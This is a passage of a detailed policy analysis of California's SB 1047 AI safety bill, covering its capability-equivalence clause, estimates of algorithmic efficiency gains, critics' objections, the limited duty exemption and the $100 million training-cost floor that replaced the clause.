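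| Date of the 2024 standard | Improvement by July 2025 | Equivalent 2024 compute | Range with a 2.2-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 5.2 times | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 1 July | 3 times | 6.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 31 December | 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^25 |

The model just reaches the 2024 level under a January standard but falls well short under a December standard, and even a favorable error would not close the gap. Adding reasoning training would widen the difference between the two results. Under the January standard, the tenfold saving from that training alone would make the run equivalent to 2 × 10^26 operations, whereas a December standard could include the same techniques and cancel the advantage.

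Two developers that agreed on 1 July could still have reached different answers. A model trained on a lot of computer code might match the 2024 level on HumanEval but trail on MMLU, so the result would depend on how much weight each test received. The most likely forecast, 6 × 10^25, is below 10^26, but the range around it extends above that threshold. Judging by the Llama 3.1 scores, the model would be expected to score about 1 point lower on MMLU and 2.4 points lower on HumanEval. A developer that considered those scores similar would have had to secure the model and write a safety protocol before training, or claim the exemption. Another with the same plans could have decided that its model fell short and begun training with no duties under the bill.

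Models far from the boundary would have been easy to classify. Under the July standard and the same assumptions, the doubtful cases in mid-2025 would have been training runs of between about 1.5 × 10^25 and 7.3 × 10^25 operations. A university training a model with 10^24 operations could have been confident that its model was not equivalent. But leading companies were training models in the doubtful range. Epoch AI gives a figure above or close to 10^25 operations for 25 models, and 17 of them are in that range, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

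## Why critics said a fixed 2024 standard would cover ever more models

In mid-2025, the training runs near the boundary still cost millions of dollars, and many belonged to leading companies. That would have changed because the capability-equivalence clause held the standard at the 2024 level. As training methods improved, a smaller run would have been enough to meet it each year.

The size of that run follows from the condition *f*(*b*) today ≥ *f*(10^26) in 2024. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. Then *b* operations in year *t* achieve as much as *b* × *g*^(*t* − 2024) operations did in 2024, and the model reaches the reference level once this product equals 10^26. The smallest sufficient run is therefore

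*b* = 10^26 / *g*^(*t* − 2024)

If *g* is 3, a developer needs about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and 1.4 × 10^23 in 2030. The 2030 figure is about a fifth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

Operations also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cites rough calculations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million to $110 million in 2024, depending on the chips. The table uses $100 million as the starting cost.

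| Year | Operations needed to match the 2024 level (*g* = 3) | Cost of that run | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $6.6 million | $59 million |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $430,000 | $35 million |
| 2030 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $28,000 | $21 million |

The numerical test, shown in the last column, had a milder version of the same problem. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander worried that 10^26 operations might be trivial in thirty years, within reach of an academic consortium or a small startup. If the price of that much computation fell 1.3-fold a year, it would be about $38,000 by 2054. The price of training a model that met the clause's standard would have fallen to a similar level by 2030.

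In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, Ryan Greenblatt gave as a reason to drop the clause that operations per dollar rise more slowly and more predictably than algorithmic efficiency, so a bare count of operations would have kept covered models expensive. He accepted the risk that models trained with 10^25 operations might prove dangerous and escape the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also supported the bill, disagreed. When Wiener removed the clause in June, Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stronger.

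### How fast efficiency improves

The factor of three comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only the main training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the factor at roughly two to six. It gives the example of GPT-5, which does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

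Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve a measurement problem, which is that benchmarks become saturated too quickly to compare models several years apart. They placed models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores made it possible to compare 179 models even though no single benchmark covered them all. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

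Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency by assuming that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with slope *k*, and that better methods raise the whole line each year. If the line rises by Δ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ/*k*). They measured *k* within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation used the same methods at several sizes. The average slope was 0.168 and the yearly rise was 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The result depends heavily on the slope, since Llama 2 data alone give a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 data alone give 20. The overall uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

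For a fixed standard, the important rate is how quickly developers can reach a capability level that someone else has already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, separates this from progress at the frontier. Catching up can be quicker because a later developer knows that the level is attainable, may have learned how the leader got there, and can train on a stronger model's answers. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far, and fitted a line to them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. His overall guess was that it would fall 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

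One of these lines falls about twofold a year and another about thirty-thousandfold. A commenter on Scher's post objected that newer models are tuned more closely to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. The commenter still thought threefold a year was too low a rate for catching up.

The objection about tuning matters less for predicting the bill's coverage than for measuring real progress. The clause used benchmarks to define equivalence, so tuning a model to do well on them would have moved it closer to being covered, whatever its real abilities. A rate of benchmark improvement that exaggerates real progress could therefore still have predicted coverage fairly well.

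In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates and settled on a rate of about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. His estimate covers all training, including reasoning training, and he warned that the evidence was poor. The table applies several of these rates to 2026, with the same starting price and fall in computing prices for each.

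| Yearly factor *g* | Source of the estimate | Operations needed in 2026 | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of the Epoch AI interval | 2.5 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 3 | The 2024 paper | 1.1 × 10^25 | $6.6 million |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10 | Best guess from Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 | $590,000 |
| 20 | Scher's overall guess | 2.5 × 10^23 | $150,000 |
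| 50 | High end of the Epoch AI interval | 4.0 × 10^22 | $24,000 |

After only two years, the highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest. Nobody voting on the bill in 2024 could have known whether in 2026 it would cover a few dozen companies or thousands of small teams.

The formula becomes less believable the further ahead it is projected. At a factor of 10, it predicts that 10^20 operations will be enough in 2030, which one H100 chip could perform in about three days. One reason for doubt is that many improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's summary, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave the same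 way, *g* shrinks as the required run gets smaller, and the minimum falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

That evidence is also weak in one respect, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extends its conclusions to 10^23. Better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress, may not depend on scale in the same way. The formula is a reasonable guide for two or three years after 2024 but a poor one for 2030.

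### What the critics objected to

In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Dean Ball accepted that few existing models met the test but said he was concerned about the years to come. As computing became more available and methods improved, he expected that "open-source models that match the performance of GPT-4 will become more common". Models matching GPT-3.5 were already common, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop. He also objected to treating Mistral, a French startup less than a year old with probably fewer than 50 employees, as the same kind of company as Meta. OpenAI had been a minor company a few years earlier, and Ball wanted more newcomers to follow it.

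GPT-4 was a poor example of the level the bill finally set, but Ball was writing about the February draft, whose standard was unclear. The March rewrite put the standard well above GPT-4, which scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Grok 3, a likely reference model for 2024, scores 138.7. The higher standard delayed the problem Ball described but did not remove it.

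Ball's forecast about GPT-4 itself came true within months. The open-weight models DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B roughly matched GPT-4's score by June 2024. Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July, and Mistral Large 2, from the startup Ball had named, passed it later that year.

Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, objected to the clause's effect on competition. He thought it was meant to keep anyone who matched the big companies' performance with a smaller model from having lower compliance costs. Under a threshold based only on compute, a more efficient developer would spend less on training and also avoid the bill's duties. Under the clause, the developer would still spend less on training but would have to meet those duties.

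Mowshowitz answered that the purpose was safety, and that the bill counted operations only because they were the best available sign of advanced capabilities. He was probably right about the purpose, since the committee's staff described it the same way. Chilson's point about the effect still holds, and it would have mattered more as training costs fell. Alexander had estimated that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of a next-generation model, or at most $1 million on a $100 million run. If the tests cost $1 million regardless of the run's size, they would add 15 percent to the cost of the $6.6 million run of 2026 and cost more than twice as much as the $430,000 run of 2028. Published test methods might make testing cheaper, but cheaper training does not make it much cheaper to protect a model from well-funded attackers.

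Whether this is unfair depends on how dangerous the models are. If the cheaper model can do the same harm, exempting it would reward its developer for creating the same risk for less money. If neither model is dangerous, the clause would have protected large companies from smaller competitors without making anyone safer.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee also quotes a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which predicted that the thresholds would be out of date after a year and that legislators would then have to amend the law. This was a good criticism of the numerical test, because with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using a third as many operations a year later. The criticism fits the clause less well, because the clause would have covered the new model without an amendment. Legislators would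 have needed to amend the clause only if they thought it had come to cover too much.

The coalition also objected that the bill equated size with risk. It argued that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because smaller or weaker models can be much more dangerous than large and capable ones. The clause partly addressed this objection by covering models based on their performance rather than their size. It did not address the concern about weaker models, because general performance is also only a rough sign of danger.

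No prominent critic seems to have argued that the clause would eventually cover every model. Alexander mentioned unnamed people on Twitter who thought the bill would ban "all AI", but they were talking about the whole bill. Among named critics, Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, came closest. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he called the definition of a covered model "extremely broad" and thought it might include many open-source models that posed little risk, but he did not base this on rising efficiency. Mowshowitz replied that the definition was clearly not too broad in 2024 and would not be for the next few years, though he conceded that the concern would later become reasonable.

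### The case for keeping the standard fixed

The main reply to these objections is that a capability is just as dangerous when developers can reach it more cheaply. Mowshowitz considered the possibility that by 2027 much smaller models would perform at the level of the next generation and the bill would begin to apply to many more companies. He did not think this would make the bill too broad, because a model's capabilities are what they are, even if training it took only 10^25 operations.

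Alexander used similar reasoning to defend a fixed number of operations. If the threshold rose automatically as computing grew, it would one day pass the point at which models become dangerous, and dangerous models below it would be exempt. *The Closing Window* likewise concludes that once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below a compute threshold, governments have to lower the threshold. The clause would have done this without a new vote.

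Cheaper training may even increase the danger. Epoch AI notes that novices may be able to afford to train models that can help them develop biological weapons soon after the leading models gain that ability. A few large companies with security staff and reputations to protect are easier to supervise than thousands of small groups.

The reply's most basic assumption is that the 2024 level was dangerous. Greenblatt thought the first models above 10^26 operations probably would not have hazardous capabilities. If so, the same reasoning counts against covering later models that only match that level, because a capability that was harmless in 2024 is still harmless when it costs less.

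It also assumes that two models with equal benchmark scores are equally dangerous. Ho and colleagues found that models with similar overall capability can have different strengths. Anthropic's models, for example, did better than their index scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A small model might match a large one from 2024 on mathematics and programming but do much worse on questions about pathogens, or the reverse.

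A fixed standard also takes no account of improvements in society's defenses. Alexander imagined that by the time AI models could help attack a power grid, the power company might have better models to protect it, and intelligence agencies might have better models for preventing nuclear terrorism. *Thoughts on SB 1047* makes the related point that a developer could not release the weights of a model with hazardous capabilities until the world had become robust enough that those capabilities were no longer hazardous. Software that could break into hospital networks in 2024 may be useless once hospitals have fixed the flaws it exploits. Defenses against biological weapons improve more slowly because they require vaccines, factories and public agencies as well as software. A fixed standard therefore makes more sense for some of the harms the bill covered than for others, but the clause used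 one standard for all of them.

Finally, the reply holds only if another model at the same level adds to the danger. This is doubtful once a developer has published the weights of such a model. Anyone who wants to misuse that capability can then download the model, and a later one of equal ability gives them little they did not already have.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the clause could have applied to people training models at home, whom California would have had no practical way to identify. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

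### Models that have reached the 2024 level

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to check the prediction. Epoch AI gives the two most likely reference models similar scores, 138.7 for Grok 3 and 137.2 for GPT-4.5. A score of about 139 is therefore a reasonable approximation of what 10^26 operations achieved in 2024 without reasoning training.

A standard that included the techniques of December 2024 would have been higher. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released that month, scores 142.3. Its successor o3, which OpenAI announced a few days later and released in April 2025, scores 147.1. Epoch AI does not list either model's training compute, so neither is a confirmed reference model, but their scores show how much higher the standard might have been.

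At least twelve models that Epoch AI believes took fewer than 10^26 operations to train score above 139. DeepSeek made three of them, Anthropic made one, and Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai made two each. The costs in the table assume the 2024 price of $100 million for 10^26 operations.

| Model | Developer and release date | Training compute (operations) | Index score | Cost of compute at 2024 prices |
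|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | $66 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 | $5 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 | $6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | $10 million |

These costs leave out staff, data, experiments and failed runs. They also leave out the cost of any stronger model whose answers a developer used for training.

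The number of models that pass depends on the standard. Eight of the twelve exceed o1's score, and three (GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) exceed o3's. The scores are also uncertain. The interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 147, so that model may really be weaker than Grok 3, but for six of the twelve, the whole interval lies above Grok 3's.

The compute figures are also estimates, and Epoch AI labels the one for GPT-5 "speculative", but the finding does not depend on exact figures. Nine of the twelve models have openly available weights, and each took an estimated total of fewer than 10^25 operations. Even if the true figures were ten times higher, all nine would still fall below the numerical threshold, and only the clause could have covered them.

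Efficiency also improved faster than threefold a year. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model scores 141.7 and took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a twenty-fifth of the numerical threshold. That is a gain of about tenfold a year from January 2024, the same as Ho's best guess. At threefold a year, the formula would have given a minimum of about 2 × 10^25 operations for May 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from reasoning training, which became common only after legislators had dropped the clause.

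Still smaller runs may have been enough by 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February of that year, scores 144.1. Epoch AI lists no compute estimate for it, but the model's full name indicates that it has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^23 operations

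That would cost about $540,000 at 2024 prices. The number of tokens is a guess, but even 100 trillion would bring the total to only 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba may also have trained the model on a larger model's answers. If so, a newcomer without such a model could not easily repeat the result at that price.

Ball's prediction about open models therefore held up well. The original DeepSeek-R1, released with open weights in January 2025, scores 139.3, so an open model reached roughly the 2024 level within weeks of the end of that year. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, but neither was a tiny startup, and no hobbyist developed any of the twelve models. The only university among the developers, Tsinghua, built one of the models with Z.ai. The cost of the final training run had fallen to a few million dollars, but the expertise and experiments behind it remained expensive.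 Most of the developers were Chinese, and California would have had trouble enforcing duties against a company with no business in the state.

Supporters of the clause can make a good argument from the same data. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations, was Anthropic's. If the estimates are right, neither would have met the numerical test. Without the clause, a bill aimed at the most capable models would have missed two of the best models of 2025, both from leading American developers. The committee's staff feared this when they wrote that the 10^26 metric might soon be insufficient.

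By 2026 the standard no longer distinguished leading models from ordinary ones. At least 29 models released in the first half of that year, from nine companies, score 144 or more, including OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano. The top two are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. A model at the 2024 level was by then more than 20 points behind the top score, and its developer would still have needed the bill's exemption for weaker models to avoid most of the duties.

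### What would have stayed outside

Growing coverage meant that a larger share of each year's new models would have met the fixed standard. Existing models below it, such as GPT-4 at 125.8 and Llama 3.1 405B at 127.7, would never have been covered just because time had passed.

Developers who adapted someone else's model would also have avoided most of the duties, because the bill placed these on the original developer. This would have protected many of the startups and researchers that critics worried about, since adapting an open model is far cheaper than training a new one.

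Small general-purpose models were less likely to stay outside the definition. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, both score about 131 and would have been outside it. A year later, small models such as Qwen 3.5 Flash could pass the 2024 level, so developers could not have relied on small size to keep their models exempt for long.

Specialized models trained with no more than 10^26 operations would have stayed outside SB 1047's definition of a covered model, however fast AI progressed. A model that forecasts weather or reads medical scans cannot answer the questions in a general benchmark, and better training would not change that. The same would have been true of a model that designs proteins, even if it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The definition did not include the lower threshold that President Biden's executive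 order set for biological models.

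## The exemption for models no more capable than ones judged safe

Defenders of SB 1047 expected the limited duty exemption to spare some models at the 2024 level from the full duties. The exemption released a covered model from most of the duties if its developer could rule out hazardous capabilities, either by testing the model after training or by showing before training that it would be weaker than one already judged safe.

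A developer that used this comparison to claim the exemption could skip the security measures, the safety protocol and the tests. Under the 16 April text on LegiScan, the developer still had to report certain safety incidents and, if it sold access to the model, publish its prices.

The bill allowed comparison with either of two kinds of model:

- a model that the bill did not cover and that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities"
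- another model that was already exempt

### How the comparison changed

Wiener kept these two options throughout but changed what a developer had to show.

| Version | Required comparison | Required confidence that the model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Lower performance on all relevant benchmarks | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability |
| 8 April to 16 May | Lower performance on all relevant benchmarks, and no greater general capability | Same as 7 February |
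| 5 June | "Equal or lesser general capability" | "Reasonable assurance" that there was none |

Under California's February text, low scores alone were enough for the exemption, so a model that did badly on exam questions but was very good at planning and carrying out long tasks could have qualified. The condition on general capability closed that gap, although the bill did not define "general capability" or explain how to measure it.

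The June phrase "equal or lesser" differs from "not greater" when neither model is clearly ahead. A model that is better at programming and worse at chemistry than another may not have greater general capability, but its developer would struggle to show that its capability is equal or lesser. The treatment of benchmarks changed more. The June definition of a covered model in LegiScan no longer mentioned them, which left no "relevant" benchmarks on which a model had to score lower. A model that only equaled an exempt one could now qualify. But the same amendments deleted the capability-equivalence clause, so no draft combined that clause with the easier comparison.

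### Why a model outside the bill was little help

A model covered only for its performance could almost never qualify for the exemption by comparison with an uncovered one. The clause covered a model if, roughly, its expected overall performance was at or above the 2024 reference level, so an uncovered model had to be below that level. To be exempt, the covered model had to score lower than the uncovered one on every benchmark. Its overall performance would then also be lower, however one weights the benchmarks, which would put it below the reference level and outside the clause.

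The one exception arises because the clause relies on expectations. If an uncovered model performed much better than anyone could reasonably have predicted, later developers could have compared their models with it. Such cases would have been rare, and a model that surprised its own developer is a poor example of one that manifestly lacks dangerous abilities.

This comparison was more useful for models that met the numerical test but performed poorly. Ryan Greenblatt expected few of these, giving as examples very large training runs on a narrow subject or with inefficient methods. The comparison could still mislead for such models, since a large model of protein sequences could have qualified for the exemption even if it helped someone design a pathogen. As a safeguard, the bill disallowed an exemption if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks.

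### The first exemption at the 2024 level

A developer could use the clause only if a stronger model was already exempt. That model might have qualified by comparison with an even stronger one, but the first model in the chain had to be one whose developer had directly ruled out hazardous capabilities.

In practice, a developer claiming the exemption had to test a finished model, and the tests had to allow for later modifications and a margin of safety. If the model passed, the developer certified the methods and results to the Frontier Model Division. By then the developer had already met the duties that applied before and during training, so the exemption mainly spared it the safeguards required at release and the yearly certifications.

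Zvi Mowshowitz thought he could already give reasonable assurance for the models available in spring 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. He accepted that users could get around any existing model's safeguards, so he concluded that developers should test their models as if the safeguards were absent. The June text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the required confidence in a model's safety among the provisions that opponents misrepresented.

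### If a leading model was exempt

Suppose that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 in August 2025, found no hazardous capabilities and claimed the exemption. A company then planning a model like gpt-oss-120b could have claimed the exemption before training, because its model would be clearly weaker. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.6. With the exemption, the company's main burden would have been a certification and perhaps a fee.

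The effective threshold would then have been the level of the strongest exempt model rather than the 2024 level, and it would have risen whenever a developer cleared a better model. This would have largely answered the complaint that the bill's coverage would keep growing. The vagueness of "similar" performance would also have mattered less, since a developer unsure whether the bill covered its model could have claimed the exemption as a precaution.

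A model close in capability to the exempt one would have been less certain to qualify. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.4, only 1.6 points below GPT-5, and models with similar overall scores often have different strengths. Until June, a new model could not qualify by comparison if it did at least as well as the exempt one on even one benchmark. If a weaker model has a 90 percent chance of scoring lower on each of ten benchmarks, and the results are independent, its chance of scoring lower on all ten is only 35 percent. Real benchmark results are correlated, so the true chance would be higher, but the developer also had to make the forecast before training. Greenblatt suggested relaxing the requirement because a literal reading could be "very noisy and problematic". The bill's test for exempting models was stricter than its test for covering them, since coverage depended on general performance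 and the exemption on every benchmark.

The June text would also have made a first exemption more valuable by changing the test for hazardous capabilities. Under earlier drafts, a capability was hazardous if it made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause than it would be without any covered model. The June version excluded only non-exempt covered models from that comparison, so whatever exempt models could already do would no longer have counted against a new model. Mowshowitz had proposed a similar change so that a developer would not be blamed because a criminal happened to use its model instead of an equally suitable safe one.

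All of this depended on a leading developer claiming the exemption, and from 16 April the bill let developers decide whether to seek it. A company that already had strong security and ran its own tests might have saved little by claiming it, while helping its competitors. The Frontier Model Division's listed duties also did not include publishing the names of exempt models, so a newcomer might have had to rely on the developer of an exempt model to announce the exemption.

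### If no leading model could be exempt

The exemption would have been much less useful if the leading developers could not rule out hazardous capabilities. A startup planning a model at the 2024 level would have had no exempt model to compare it with, so it would have had to meet all the pre-training duties. So would the growing number of other developers able to reach that level.

Weaker models could still have qualified for the exemption even if the leading model was dangerous. If the leaders were at 160 on the index and the startup at 140, the startup's model might still have passed its own tests after training. Other developers could then have relied on that result for even weaker models. The duties would have stayed in place for everyone only if no developer could clear even a model at the 2024 level.

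In that case Mowshowitz would have kept the duties in place, however cheap the models were to train. That is reasonable if developers have found real dangers. It is harder to defend if the models are harmless but nobody has tests good enough to prove it, since many small developers would then have these duties only because the tests are inadequate. Greenblatt therefore concluded that better methods for ruling out dangerous capabilities would help both people who fear catastrophe and people who fear excessive regulation.

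### Certification and honest mistakes

A developer that claimed the exemption before training had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and take account of applicable government guidance and industry best practices. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, written about the February draft, Dean Ball warned that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked four years in jail. He acknowledged the main difficulty with this warning, which is that perjury usually requires a knowingly false statement, and a forecast about an untrained model is inherently uncertain.

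That difficulty largely undermines the warning. A developer could have lied about the facts behind its forecast, such as the results of small experiments, but an honest forecast that proved wrong would not have been a knowing falsehood. Brookings also says that opponents misrepresented the meaning of perjury. Mowshowitz added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases, citing 300 to 400 federal prosecutions a year. This is weaker evidence because state prosecutors would handle a false certification to a California agency.

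Wiener soon added protection for good-faith errors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, a developer that made such an error was still treated as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. Because the 30 days ran from the end of training, a developer that discovered its error after three months of sales could not use this protection.

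Under the bill's test for unreasonable exemptions, a risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model or one of several named bodies had identified it by the time of release. A danger that nobody had found by then would probably not have made the exemption unreasonable.

Greenblatt also asked what would happen if one developer claimed an exemption, a second relied on it to exempt a weaker model, and a court then rejected the first claim. The bill had no rule for this. The second developer could probably have defended its earlier reliance as reasonable, but it would have needed a new basis for the exemption from then on. If dozens of developers had relied on the same leading model, one ruling could have put all their exemptions in doubt.

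### How automatic the relief was

Mowshowitz called the exemption "automatic" for a model less capable than one already exempt, and he expected exemptions to become easier to get over time. He was nearly right about developers well behind an exempt model. But no exempt model would have existed when the bill took effect, so the first developers would have had to meet the pre-training duties. Ball was right that these duties were substantial and fell on anyone who could not certify a model in advance.

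Greenblatt thought the exemption was a major reason the bill would apply only to dangerous models. He doubted that the first models above 10^26 operations would be dangerous, so he expected exemptions to be common. He forecast that about three organizations would be close enough to the frontier to need precautions until they had tested their models, and that the rest could claim the exemption at once. He supported the bill on the condition that the exemption worked in practice. He would oppose it if courts rejected exemptions even for models that developers could show to be safe, which he thought included GPT-4.

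### Why the Assembly removed it

The exemption outlasted the capability-equivalence clause by about two weeks. For a hearing on 18 June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to remove the exemption. The committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) show that it voted that day to pass the bill as amended. The vote was eight to none, and the amended text followed on 20 June, according to FastDemocracy.

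The Assembly staff's first reason was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "catch-22" because a developer could not assess a model without first training it.

The Senate committee's staff had answered this argument in April. The bill required a developer only to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. A developer that could not rule them out could still train the model after putting the protections in place, and the staff expected most developers to do so. By June, making this determination was optional. The Chamber was therefore wrong that the bill prevented training, but right that a leading developer could rarely claim the exemption in advance. The objection was weak for less advanced developers, who could compare their plans with an exempt model instead of testing their own.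 The Assembly staff did not discuss that option.

The staff's second reason was that the bill treated all models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This fits poorly with another passage in their analysis, which says that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove "completely harmless" and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years. Their remedy was to let regulators change the compute threshold starting in 2027. Raising the threshold could exempt models only as a class, so a harmless model still above it would remain covered.

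After the change, every developer of a covered model had to set up a safety program and assess the model's risks. The California Legislature's final text also required each developer to submit a statement of compliance to the Attorney General. A developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it could no longer use that argument to avoid the duties before training. Greenblatt regretted the removal of the exemption, which he thought would raise costs without improving safety. He expected the costs to be highest for developers behind the frontier, whom the exemption had protected. But a minimum training cost replaced the clause, so far fewer of those developers would have been covered.

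## The 100-million-dollar floor that replaced the clause

Until June 2024, SB 1047 defined a covered model as one that met either a compute test or a performance test. The amendments of 5 June deleted the performance test and added a cost threshold to the compute test. Under the amended text, which the website LegiPlex reproduces, a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train, and that much computing power had to cost more than $100 million at "average market prices of cloud compute as reasonably assessed by the developer". From 2026, the dollar figure would have risen each year with the California Consumer Price Index.

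The bill now covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. A model at the 2024 level was no longer covered if its developer had needed only 2 × 10^25 operations to train it. Nor was a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations if that computing cost only $84 million, or one whose developer spent $110 million on slow chips and reached 8 × 10^25 operations.

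The cost was hypothetical because it was based on market prices rather than what the developer had paid. A company that owned its chips, or got them at a discount from an investor, had to use the same prices as one that rented them. The amendments made a similar change to the section on penalties. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed that change because it kept developers from using creative accounting to make a model look cheap.

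Wiener, who announced the new definition shortly before the text appeared, said it was meant to protect small companies. According to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, he also did not want to cover people making smaller models and wanted the bill to be "light touch". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes him as saying that the bill now focused on "well-resourced developers" and left startups free of new burdens. Two days after the change, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that entrepreneurs were stepping up their campaign against the bill while Wiener tried to calm them.

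Wiener's office wrote in its description of the original bill, on the California State Senate website, that systems at the threshold of 10^26 operations "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". If that was right, the new cost condition excluded no developers in 2024, and the amendment's only immediate effect came from deleting the performance test.

### What 10^26 operations cost

The two conditions together set a single minimum, which changes with the price of computing:

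minimum compute = the larger of 10^26 and *F* / *p*

Here *F* is the dollar floor and *p* is the market price of one operation. If 10^26 operations cost more than *F*, the price condition has no effect and coverage starts at 10^26 operations. If they cost less, coverage starts at *F*/*p*, the number of operations *F* dollars would buy.

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer had to convert operations into chip-hours to estimate the cost. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) shows how. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that some developers use for training. At 40 percent of full speed, it performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour.

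The older A100 chip was slower and cheaper to rent. Clark assumed it ran at 60 percent of full speed and rented for $0.80 an hour, which gives a cost of $119 million. Mowshowitz rounded the two results to $70 million and $110 million. At $70 million, coverage starts near 1.4 × 10^26 operations. At $110 million, the price condition has no effect and coverage starts at 10^26.

Clark added 50% to his H100 figure for bugs and failed runs, bringing it to $104 million. The bill probably did not allow this addition, because it counted only the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Work a developer had abandoned would not have counted toward either condition.

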